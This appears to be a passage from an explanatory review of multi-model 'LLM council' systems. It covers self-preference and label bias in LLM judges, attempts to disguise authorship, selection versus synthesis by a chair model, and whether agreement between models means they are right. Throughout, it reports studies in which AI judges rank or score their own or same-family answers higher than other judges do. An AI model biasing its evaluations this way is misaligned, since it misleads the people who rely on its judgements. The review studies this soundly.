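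Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested labels in a task closer to reviewing and found the opposite tendency. They wanted material with no style to recognise, so they asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. The models wrote none of the text, but their choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

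For each judge, Chae and colleagues then paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost the same without labels. The judge scored each selection twice more, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by an average of 0.43 points on a scale of 1 to 7. Whether the judge had actually made the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points.

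All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges gave higher scores under their own label and lower scores under another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under their own label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered scores under another model's label more.

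The effect also appeared in ordinary prose. The same ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and a separate model reworded them all in a uniform style. The self-label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10, along with the scores for novelty and excitement. But it lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1, so the judges didn't simply become more generous.

Real model names can have a different effect, because they also carry a reputation. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. False labels shifted the judges' preferences by up to 50 percentage points. Gemini was harsh on its own text when the label was correct and gave up to 21 points more to text labelled "Claude". Reviewers in a council that shows names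 could therefore favour a famous brand over their own work, and hiding the names prevents this as well as favouritism towards their own name.

### What is left when the names are gone

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles the review stage of a council. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked on the medical platform OpenEvidence. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers, including its own, without seeing any names. The order of the answers was random for every judge and question.

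Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares how the author and the other judges rank the same answer. With J judges, where r(k) is the rank that judge k gives to the answer written by model j:

Answer Rank Bias of j = [sum of r(k) over all judges k other than j] / (J − 1) − r(j)

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven rank it fifth on average, its bias on that question is +3.

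On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight showed this bias. The ranks in the table follow from the bias and from how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answer | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
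| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answer first or second, while the other judges ranked it in the middle of the list. Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers by a much smaller margin, but the other judges already ranked them second on average. It could therefore move them up by only about one place, and it moved them up by nearly that much.

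A model's bias towards its own answers can appear in its rankings even when it isn't visible in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. This can happen if Terra generally scores answers lower than the other judges do, but reduces its own scores by less. A bias like Terra's could therefore affect councils that ask for rankings, as Karpathy's does.

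Ansari and colleagues had given the judges five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. To check whether the criteria were causing the bias, they repeated the ranking without them on 100 questions. The bias was +1.26, practically the same as with the criteria. This version is closer to llm-council, whose ranking prompt gives no criteria. The bias was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, when the models judged simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient.

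The preference extends to models from the same company. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own company 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show directly whether a model favours its sibling. We can estimate that roughly by combining it with the other average, which is that models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. If every judge counts equally, the two figures imply that a model ranks its own answer about 1.4 places higher than judges from other companies do, and its sibling's answer about 1.15 places higher. Most of the preference would then also apply to answers the model didn't write.

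For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with every author's name showing. Self-preference fell slightly, from +1.24 places with names hidden to +1.15 with names showing, a change of −0.094 (95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040). It should have grown if names were its main cause. Hiding the names therefore removed none of the bias. Ansari and colleagues conclude that hiding identity "addresses very little of the effect", because the change was only about 8% of the bias. This wording could wrongly suggest that hiding the names removed that 8%.

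Showing names also doesn't necessarily make judges rank their own answers lower. Answer Rank Bias is the difference between a model's ranking of its own answer and the other judges' rankings of it, so it also falls if the other judges rank the answer higher, which a well-known name could cause. Claude Opus 5 was the only model whose bias individually changed by a statistically significant amount. The answers were labelled with model names rather than "your own answer", so a model that didn't know exactly which version it was might not have recognised its own. This could explain why Chae and colleagues found a clear effect from self-labels while Ansari and colleagues found almost none from names.

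Names mattered more in another comparison. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain how risky different kinds of merchants are for payment companies and then score one another's explanations on a ten-point scale. With the names showing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points higher than the other judges did, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 points higher. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored their own work about 0.3 points lower than the other judges did. Replacing the names with "Expert 1" to "Expert 5" shrank these differences by 25.8% on average but reversed none of them.

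Three of these five models are also members of Karpathy's council, so letting members vote on their own answers there may help Grok 4 and hurt GPT-5.1 and Claude. This evidence is only suggestive, because each model wrote a single set of explanations and the judges gave scores, not ranks. The 26 payment experts who scored the same explanations gave lower scores than the models did, and the scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude were closest to theirs. So when a model scores itself lower than its peers score it, the peers may be too generous.

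The size and direction of the effect seem to depend on the models, as they did in *Agents-as-Peers*, and on the exact label. But in both the clinical and the payment study, most of the self-preference remained after the names were hidden.

### Recognising oneself, or liking what is familiar

Models are generally poor at saying whether they wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to identify which of the ten had written each sample, and all scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, most models almost always answered no. Other studies have had mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one that found models had some ability to recognise their own text, one that found clear ability only in some models, and one that found no consistent ability. In the last study,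 models asked to pick out their own answer chose the one they thought best.

A model may still react differently to its own text without being able to identify it. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and researchers can measure how uncertain it is at each step. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and largest in those with about 70 billion. If the difference keeps growing with size, the large models that people put in councils would show it too.

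This kind of familiarity could make a judge prefer a text without knowing who wrote it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) looked for such a preference with judges that never saw their own output. They had a judge from each of four open-weight model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four families. They checked whether a family's answers won more often with that family's judge than with the other three.

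All four families did better with their own judge, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma) out of 100. Two people also compared some of the answers without knowing where they came from. Taking their verdicts into account didn't weaken the effect, so the family judges weren't just recognising better answers that the other judges had missed. This check is rough, because the two people agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

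Simply checking whether a Qwen judge favours Qwen answers over the rest mostly measures how good the answers are. By that method, the Qwen judge appeared strongly biased (16 points) and the Yi judge not at all, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Comparing different judges on the same answers gave Qwen and Yi the same bias, 7.6 points. Answer Rank Bias also compares judges on the same answers, so it avoids this problem.

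Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, a judge gave each token about twice the probability when the answer came from its own family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since models in the same family might share both a writing style and a standard for good answers. But the result is consistent with the estimate from the clinical questions, where a model seemed to favour answers from another model in its family nearly as much as its own.

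### Disguising the author

If a judge favours its own style, rewording its answer should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. A judge then compared its own answer with a competitor's, once in each order, and the researchers kept only the verdicts that didn't change with the order. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the competitor's was right, so preferring its own was clearly a mistake.

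In these cases, judges were more likely to prefer their own answer when they also said it was theirs (a correlation of 0.63). Recognition could be causing the preference, but a model that doesn't know which answer it wrote may also claim the one it likes best, as in the study with no consistent recognition.

A better test is to change the wording of the judge's own answer. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in it with synonyms. The judges then chose the competitor's right answer more often. For example, Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. People who compared the original and altered answers saw no difference in quality. The same change affected judges less when the answer belonged to another model, so the judges weren't simply reacting to worse writing.

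The improvement was modest. A disguise can also make a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Across all cases in which exactly one answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell for three, including DeepSeek-V3. Self-recognition fell only slightly in some models (from 67.0% to 65.9% for Kimi K2), so the disguise may not have worked by hiding the author.

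Mahbub and Feng expected a fuller rewriting to work better. They had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that the two answers would no longer differ in style. Instead, the judges more often recognised their own answers and more often wrongly preferred them. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that once both answers sounded alike, the judge chose the one it agreed with, because its own answer gave the option it had already picked and the competitor's still argued for a different one.

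To compare the influence of style and belief, one experiment showed the judge its own option defended in the competitor's words and the competitor's option defended in the judge's words. The three larger models became more likely to choose the competitor's option, so their own style of explanation could outweigh their earlier choice. The two smaller models did not. Style and belief therefore both seem to matter, to degrees that vary by model.

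A weakness of the paraphrasing test is that the judge itself rewrote an argument it disagreed with. It was told to keep the meaning, but it may still have made the argument less convincing. Having a neutral model rewrite both answers would have been fairer. Even a perfect rewrite, however, wouldn't change the judge's belief about which answer is right. In the maple example, GPT-5.1 can still tell which answer agrees with it about the red pigment, however the answers are worded. Removing this preference completely would mean asking reviewers to rank answers without considering which one they think is right, which would defeat the purpose of the review.

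### Favouritism or poor judgement?

Some of what looks like self-preference may be ordinary error. Suppose a model gets a difficult maths problem wrong and then, as a judge, prefers its own answer to another model's correct one. It may be favouring itself, but a model that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, and it might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as often.

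*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests for self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the judge just can't tell which answer is right, it should vote for the replacement about as often as for its own. Only the extra votes for its own answer count as self-preference. The paper applies this control to the methods of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total.

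The control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. Only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. On hard mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20.0 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers, although this figure is based on only 20 problems.

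The average therefore hides differences between models, and larger ones often kept more of their bias. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B remained 23.3 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer, while the 8-billion version of Llama 3.1 was only 0.3 points more likely to do so. People usually build councils from large models, so an average that includes many small ones may understate the problem for councils.

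Roytburg and colleagues retested three judges with Mahbub and Feng's method, one of the four. Under the control, the two smaller judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed no self-preference, and Llama-4-Scout's fell from 35.3 points to 6.5. Much of the bias that Mahbub and Feng set out to reduce may therefore have been error. Error is harder to reconcile with their synonym result, because swapping in synonyms left the questions equally difficult, and judges reacted more to changes in their own answers than in others'.

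The objection is weaker against the study of clinical questions, which didn't select cases where the judge was wrong. Confusion could still have affected its results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own in position 4.5 on average, which would raise a weak answer and lower a strong one. This could explain the small biases of the two Qwen judges, whose answers the other judges ranked near the bottom. It can't explain the biases of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, because random mistakes would have moved their answers down. It could account for only about 0.2 places of GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94-place bias.

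Errors needn't be random, however. A model that is wrong about a drug will give the wrong advice and then rank the answer containing it higher. A model that is right when the other seven are wrong will also rank its own answer higher than they do, and so appear biased. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with doctors' judgements, so nobody can yet say how much of the 1.22-place difference comes from sound medical opinions, mistaken ones or a preference for familiar writing.

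The models in Chae and colleagues' study selected story ingredients, a task that involves hardly any style or factual belief. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. But some models had made better selections, and some judges scored more generously. After correcting for these differences and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points on the seven-point scale, though the judges still varied considerably around that average. These differences don't explain the effect of the labels, because each judge scored the same selection under both labels.

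A council needs to distinguish favouritism from error mainly to choose a remedy. Roytburg and colleagues' control subtracts any preference that the judge also has for another model's wrong answer, including one that arises because both models make the same mistake. That preference may not be narcissism, but it still produces a vote for a wrong answer. Leaving out self-votes would remove GPT-5.1's vote for its own account of the maple leaf, but not Grok's vote for the same account, which Grok may cast because it makes the same mistake.

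## What does the chair keep, change and leave out?

The chair can overrule the reviewers by dropping an answer they all ranked first or keeping a mistake they all pointed out. In the maple example, GPT-5.1 and Grok may both rank the wrong account of the red pigment first, but the user will read that account only if the chair keeps it.

### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

Instead of asking a chair to write, a program can return the candidate answer that the reviewers or a model judge liked best. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners*, worked out what each approach can achieve while building a system for BioASQ, a yearly competition in answering biomedical questions. A perfect selector would pick the highest-scoring candidate every time, so its average score would be:

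ceiling for selection = average over all questions of (highest score among the candidates)

No real selector can exceed this ceiling, but synthesis can end up above or below it.

Suppose the right answer is a list of two items, A and C. One model answers "A and B", and another answers "B and C". Whichever list a selector picks, it returns one right item and one wrong one. Merging the lists gives A, B and C, which includes both right items but also the wrong one.

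Galat and Rizoiu found this trade-off when they used a fixed rule to merge lists from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 83 list questions from the 2025 competition. On average, the merged lists contained 65.3% of the right items, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 64.4%. But only 65.3% of their items were right, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.5 alone. A chair could do better than the fixed rule by noticing that B is wrong, or worse by dropping C.

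A poor judge can select worse answers than a program that always returns the strongest model's answer. In Galat and Rizoiu's tests with an earlier set of models, the judge's choices scored slightly lower than the strongest model on short factual questions (0.672 against 0.678).

A synthesis can be right even when every candidate answer is wrong. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) describes such cases among answers sampled from a single model, where the synthesis kept correct steps from different attempts and avoided their errors. The synthesis disagreed with the majority answer on 5–7% of questions, and on average the disagreements helped.

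Rewriting can also introduce new faults. The synthesis prompt in *Thomson* (2026) tells the model not to mention the candidates, because phrases like "combining the best of both responses" otherwise appear in the reply. It also tells the model to ignore the candidates' formatting. Merged answers can also be too long. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026, *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*) entered two systems in which a model judge could select or merge answers. In one round, their summaries ranked third and fourth for how much of the reference text they captured, but 49th and 51st on a measure that also penalises extra text. The competing systems differed in other ways too, so merging may not be the only cause.

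### Mixing models or repeating the best one

In LLM-Blender, the ranking works as a filter, so a low-ranked answer never reaches the component that writes the new one.

Mixture-of-Agents has no ranking stage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, used the same six open models in every layer and had one of them, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, write the final answer. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers. After a correction for length, Mixture-of-Agents won 65.1% of these comparisons, against 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for WizardLM, the strongest of the six.

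Qwen's results were clearly worse when it only selected one of the six answers instead of writing a new one. Its syntheses tended to share more wording with the answers that the GPT-4 judge preferred. Qwen therefore selected among the answers to some extent as it wrote, even though nobody had told it which ones were good.

The choice of chair made a large difference. In a two-layer version with the same six members, the win rate was 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as chair and 41.5% with dbrx-instruct. WizardLM supplied the most useful candidates but was a weaker chair than Qwen, with a win rate of 52.9%, barely more than it scored alone.

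Wang and colleagues also concluded that variety helps, because six answers from six models led to a better synthesis (61.3%) than six answers from one model (56.7%). Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They sampled WizardLM six times and gave the answers to the same chair. This method, Self-MoA, won 65.7% of comparisons, against 59.1% for the mixture of six models.

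The two results conflict less than they seem to. The earlier paper's figure of 56.7% matches its result for candidates from Qwen, which was weaker than WizardLM. Its result for candidates from WizardLM is 63.8%, which is better than the mixture's. The first comparison apparently set six different models against repeated answers from a model that wasn't the strongest.

Li and colleagues explain their finding as a trade-off. They tried about 70 combinations of models and settings on each of three tests and fitted this equation:

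accuracy after synthesis = α × average quality of the candidates + β × diversity of the candidates + constant

Diversity here is roughly the number of distinct answers among the six. Both quality and diversity helped on every test, but quality helped more. On mathematics problems, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality was associated with a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for diversity. Adding a different model therefore helps only if it isn't much weaker than the others. In one test, adding Llama-3.1-8B to 30 answers from the equally strong Qwen2-7B raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a model that was 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%.

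Self-MoA depends on knowing which model is strongest. Li and colleagues tested it on a mix of general knowledge, code and mathematics questions, with a different specialist model for each subject. The best mixture of models scored 60.04, while combining repeated answers from the model with the best overall average scored 59.69. Using repeated answers from the right specialist for each subject raised the score to 62.73, but people running a council rarely know in advance which member that is.

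Later studies disagree on whether mixing models helps. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixed groups of four or more beat the best single model on formal logic, by up to 14.28 points. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams of small models did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight settings. On hard arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7%, against 58.8% for Qwen alone. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) suggests that too many different answers can make the right one harder to pick out. The first two studies used voting, debate or self-correction, so they are only indirect evidence about a chair that writes.

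Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that variety helps only if the last step is good enough at finding the best candidate. In their model, M is the average quality of the candidates, O is the quality a perfect selector would reach, and s measures the real selector, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for always choosing the best:

quality of the result = s × O + (1 − s) × M

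A mixed team beats the strongest model alone only if s is higher than this threshold:

s* = (quality of the strongest model − M) / (O − M)

If the members average 60 points, the strongest scores 70 and a perfect selector would score 80, the threshold is 0.5. A selector that recovers less than half of the 20-point gap between the average and a perfect selector would do worse than the strongest model alone.

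The experiment compared each method with a single answer from Claude Opus on 42 tasks. A team of different models had a win rate of 0.810 when a judge selected the answer, 0.496 with majority voting and 0.179 with synthesis. A team of identical models with a judge had a win rate of 0.512. The judges didn't prefer the synthesis on any task, which contradicts the result for Mixture-of-Agents.

Part of the advantage for selection is probably an artefact, because the judges that evaluated the answers overlapped with those that selected them. With independent judges, the findings kept their direction but the win rates shrank by 53–67%. But shared judges don't obviously explain why synthesis did so badly. A stronger opponent may be part of the reason, since blending a very good answer with weaker ones can easily make it worse. The model also treats synthesis as no better than picking at random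 and doesn't allow for a synthesis that beats every candidate, so it may describe poor chairs more accurately than good ones.

### An analyst and a writer in place of reviewers

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, gives the most detailed record of what a synthesis keeps. Its council consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The council replaces peer ranking with an analyst and a writer, both Grok 4.6, and the writer never sees the members' answers.

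The 100 research questions came from DRACO, a benchmark with a separate checklist for each question, and the models had to answer without searching the web. A judge model, DeepSeek Flash, gave each answer 0 to 4 on every criterion. Most criteria describe something the answer should contain, but some have a negative weight because they describe a fault. The score is:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × mark) / (4 × sum of the positive weights)

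The study also tested direct fusion, in which Grok writes the final answer in one call from the question and the same three candidates.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best candidate for each question, chosen with hindsight | 72.35 |
| Council | 70.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.52 |
| Direct fusion | 69.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.65 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |

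The council scored about the same as its best member, Claude. It beat Claude on 49 questions, lost on 49 and tied on two, and the difference of 0.47 points has a 95% confidence interval of −0.69 to 1.61. It did much better than its other two members, so it would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which of the three was strongest.

The council also scored higher than the best of the three candidates on 42 questions, which no selector can do. It scored lower on 57, and its overall score was 1.4 points below that of a perfect selector, which would need the scores in advance. By Maryanskyy and colleagues' formula, a real selector would have to recover (70.52 − 65.99) / (72.35 − 65.99) = 71% of the possible gain to match always using Claude. The council's score corresponds to 78% and direct fusion's to 49%.

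Grok scored 50.19 when it answered alone, which suggests that a chair can write a far better answer with the candidates than without them. Its solo answers were only about half as long as the council's, which probably lost it some points on a checklist that rewards coverage.

The council's lead of 1.87 points over direct fusion (95% interval 0.33 to 3.48) is weak evidence that the analyst helps, because Grok's provider attached two different version labels to its replies. All the council's answers came back as "grok-4.6-build", while direct fusion's came back under that label for 68 questions and as "grok-4.6" for the other 32. On the 68 questions where the labels match, direct fusion scored 1.69 points higher than the council (95% interval 0.62 to 2.80) and won 43 to 20, with five ties.

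By subtraction, the council won 29 of the remaining 32 questions and lost three, with an average lead of about 9.4 points. Its whole advantage therefore comes from questions on which the two methods may have used different versions of Grok. The version that wrote those 32 direct-fusion answers may have been weaker, or the questions may have happened to suit the council. Wu and colleagues can't tell which, because the labels don't show whether the model had changed and they split the questions this way only after seeing the results.

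Even with matching versions, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the analyst stage, because the council made two calls where direct fusion made one and generated about three times as much text. Any gain could come from the extra reasoning rather than from having an analyst. A fairer test would give direct fusion the same version of Grok and the same amount of working text. A second judge also favoured the council by 2.84 points on a sample of 30 questions, but it scored the same answers, so its result can't correct for differences in how they were produced.

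### Points that only one member makes

The checklists also show which points the synthesis kept. Wu and colleagues counted a criterion as met if an answer scored at least 3 out of 4 on it. They then grouped the criteria by how many of the three candidates met them.

| Candidates that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Also met by the council | Also met by direct fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
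| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The council left out 205 points that only one candidate had made, about half of all such points. In total, it left out 302 points that at least one candidate had made and added only 21 that none had. On six questions that depended on specific facts the members often didn't know, it scored 44.20, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

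This is a serious weakness, because a main reason to ask several models is that one may make a useful point the others miss. In the maple example, only Gemini explains that the tree makes its red pigment in autumn. The analyst was even told that agreement between candidates doesn't establish truth and that it should keep useful unique contributions.

The figures don't prove that the analyst or writer dropped these points because only one candidate had made them. Such points may be more obscure or harder to express. Some of the loss may also come from the scoring, since slight rewording can turn an answer that barely earned a 3 into a 2. But counting only full marks gave a similar pattern, with 54.9% of the single-candidate points surviving.

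The chair can keep a claim but drop its warnings and limits. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, gave models the written evidence from 120 UK parliamentary inquiries and asked for a report. They had rewritten one claim from each of two witnesses to include two limits, such as a small sample or a short time window. Depending on the model, the reports left out both limits for 20% to 65% of the rewritten claims they cited. A user who reads only the chair's answer can't tell that the limits are missing.

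### Two answers, traced through the analysis

Because the council saves the analysis, Wu and colleagues could follow individual points from the candidates to the final answer. Task DRACO-056, one of the council's successes, was about New Zealand's structural steel market. GPT supplied the opening year of the Te Kaha stadium and a table of employment by year. Claude suggested proxies for the missing official tonnage figures, and Gemini gave the best account of the tariffs.

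The analyst kept GPT's table but told the writer to present it as a "triangulation range, not official". It also warned against averaging incompatible figures. The final answer combined the table, this warning and Claude's method. It scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for GPT, 67.6 for Claude and 58.9 for Gemini. However, the council got 3 out of 4 for the employment figures, where GPT had full marks.

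In DRACO-048, the question was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, on a budget of €15,000. The council scored 57.4, below all three candidates (57.5, 61.0 and 65.8). Three of its lost points had different causes:

- The analyst refused to rank the insurers without comparing the wording of their policies. GPT and Gemini had each got 3 for a ranking, but the council got 1.
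- The final answer repeatedly expressed doubt about whether the budget would be enough. Gemini and Claude had full marks here, but the council got 1.
- The analyst listed the details of past claims that a buyer should request, and the writer kept the list almost word for word. The council still got only 2, because the checklist wanted them presented as case studies requested under a confidentiality agreement.

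Some of this may not count as failure, since a careful adviser might also refuse to rank insurance policies without reading them. The third point wasn't an omission, so the points counted as lost in the coverage figures shouldn't all be treated as missing information.

### How could the rankings influence the chair?

Misaghi and colleagues intended their chair to weigh both the members' answers and the reviewers' verdicts. A chair might do this by taking more material from higher-ranked answers. It might instead lightly edit the top-ranked answer, or ignore the rankings and judge the answers itself. In LLM-Blender, the model that writes the final answer cannot ignore the rankings, because it never receives the low-ranked answers.

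A resemblance between the chair's text and the top-ranked answer wouldn't show which of these is happening, because a good chair and good reviewers will often favour the same answer for the same reasons. In Mixture-of-Agents, the final text resembled the better answers even though the chair received no rankings.

A direct test would keep the answers fixed and change the rankings. If the chair weighs the rankings, the share it takes from each answer should shift gradually. If it copies the top-ranked answer, its text should switch to whichever answer is now labelled first. If it ignores the rankings, its text should change little.

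Xie and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a different task. They gave models 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, along with reviews and the authors' replies, and asked them to accept or reject each paper. In one condition, three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review argued for it. The models sided with the three vague reviews 48% of the time overall, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

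A model might have made the same decision without any reviews, so Xie and colleagues also tested each model with the paper alone. Across all eight models, the vague majority added 17 percentage points to this baseline. It added nothing for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3, so how much reviews sway the chair depends heavily on the model used.

Removing every numerical score from the reviews barely changed the result, so the models were responding to the arguments in the reviews. If a council's chair behaves the same way, withholding the average ranking, as Karpathy's program does, matters little because the chair still reads the full reviews. When two detailed reviews opposed two vague ones, the models favoured the detailed side, but a large enough majority could outweigh quality.

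Telling the models to decide independently and not just count votes cut their agreement with the vague majority from 48% to 28%. It also cut their agreement with a majority of detailed reviews that supported the real decision, from 99% to 91%. Misaghi and colleagues' prompt instead tells the chair to favour higher-ranked perspectives, so their chair may follow a mistaken majority more readily than Karpathy's.

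The comparison is limited because accepting or rejecting a paper is a choice between two options, while a chair can take paragraphs from both the winner and the loser. The conference's decision also isn't always right. The models did much better in another part of the study, on US Supreme Court cases, where they could check claims against a record. Only 2.9% of their rulings repeated a false procedural fact that Xie and colleagues had planted in one side's argument. A chair whose members answered from memory usually has no such record.

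### When the chair is also a member

Averaging the rankings reduces the effect of a reviewer's vote for its own answer, but the chair's preferences aren't averaged with anyone's. If the chair favours its own answer, the reviewers can argue against this, but they don't control the final text.

Leaving out self-votes doesn't stop the chair from favouring its own answer, because it can do that without using the rankings. If GPT-5.1 chaired the maple council, its input would include its own mistaken account of the red pigment, labelled with its name in Karpathy's design, and an answer from Grok that agreed. It might keep the mistake because it favours a familiar name or style, or because it still rates the account as correct.

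Studies of model judges suggest that this bias varies by model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine scored them more harshly, and three showed almost no bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the most favourable to itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the harshest on itself. A chair could therefore undervalue its own good answer. But judging and writing are different tasks, and a model that scores its own answer harshly may still reuse phrases from that answer.

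There is little direct evidence about chairs. Wang and colleagues give one example from Mixture-of-Agents, a question about the song "Smooth". Qwen was both a member and the chair, and its final answer "reflects a high preference for its own content". The GPT-4 judge had given Qwen's first answer a preference score of 0.35 and WizardLM's 0.99. Qwen's final answer also used details from WizardLM's, including the song's 12 weeks at number one, and scored 0.99. Qwen seems to have favoured its own material without harming the result, but one example can't show how often this happens.

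A chair that sees names may also defer to another model. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined systems in which models play different medical specialists, and found that in 28.76% of cases they relied on a specialist's role instead of checking the evidence. In one case about a pelvic scan, two specialists kept answer A, but the synthesising model chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. A famous model name could have the same effect on a council's chair.

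Researchers could measure a chair's bias toward its own answer by having each member chair in turn, using the same answers and reviews every time. They could then compare how much of each answer the synthesis keeps when the answer's author is the chair and when another member is. Running the test with and without names would separate the effect of the author's name from the effect of the answer's style and the beliefs it expresses.

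The council built by Wu and colleagues avoids the most obvious conflict because Grok wrote none of the candidates. Any council can do the same by choosing an outside model as chair. The chair should preferably come from a company with no member in the council, because the judges in Ansari and colleagues' clinical study also seemed to favour answers from their own company's other model.

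## Do the stages make answers more alike, and does agreement mean they are right?

Answers can resemble one another in style (length, layout, tone), in content (the points they make) or in judgement (the conclusion they reach). In the maple example, GPT-5.1's long answer and Grok's short one differ in style but reach the same wrong conclusion about the red pigment. Gemini's and Claude's answers could have identical headings and bullet points but share almost no facts. Uniform style is mostly a matter of taste, but uniform judgement is more serious because a council depends on its members making different mistakes.

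### Where the likeness comes from

The members answer separately, so any likeness between their first answers comes from the models themselves. According to the summary in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that even models from different families give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, which they called an "artificial hivemind". Models are less uniform on multiple-choice tests. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites measurements in which pairs of leading models with similar accuracy chose different answers to 16–38% of the questions.

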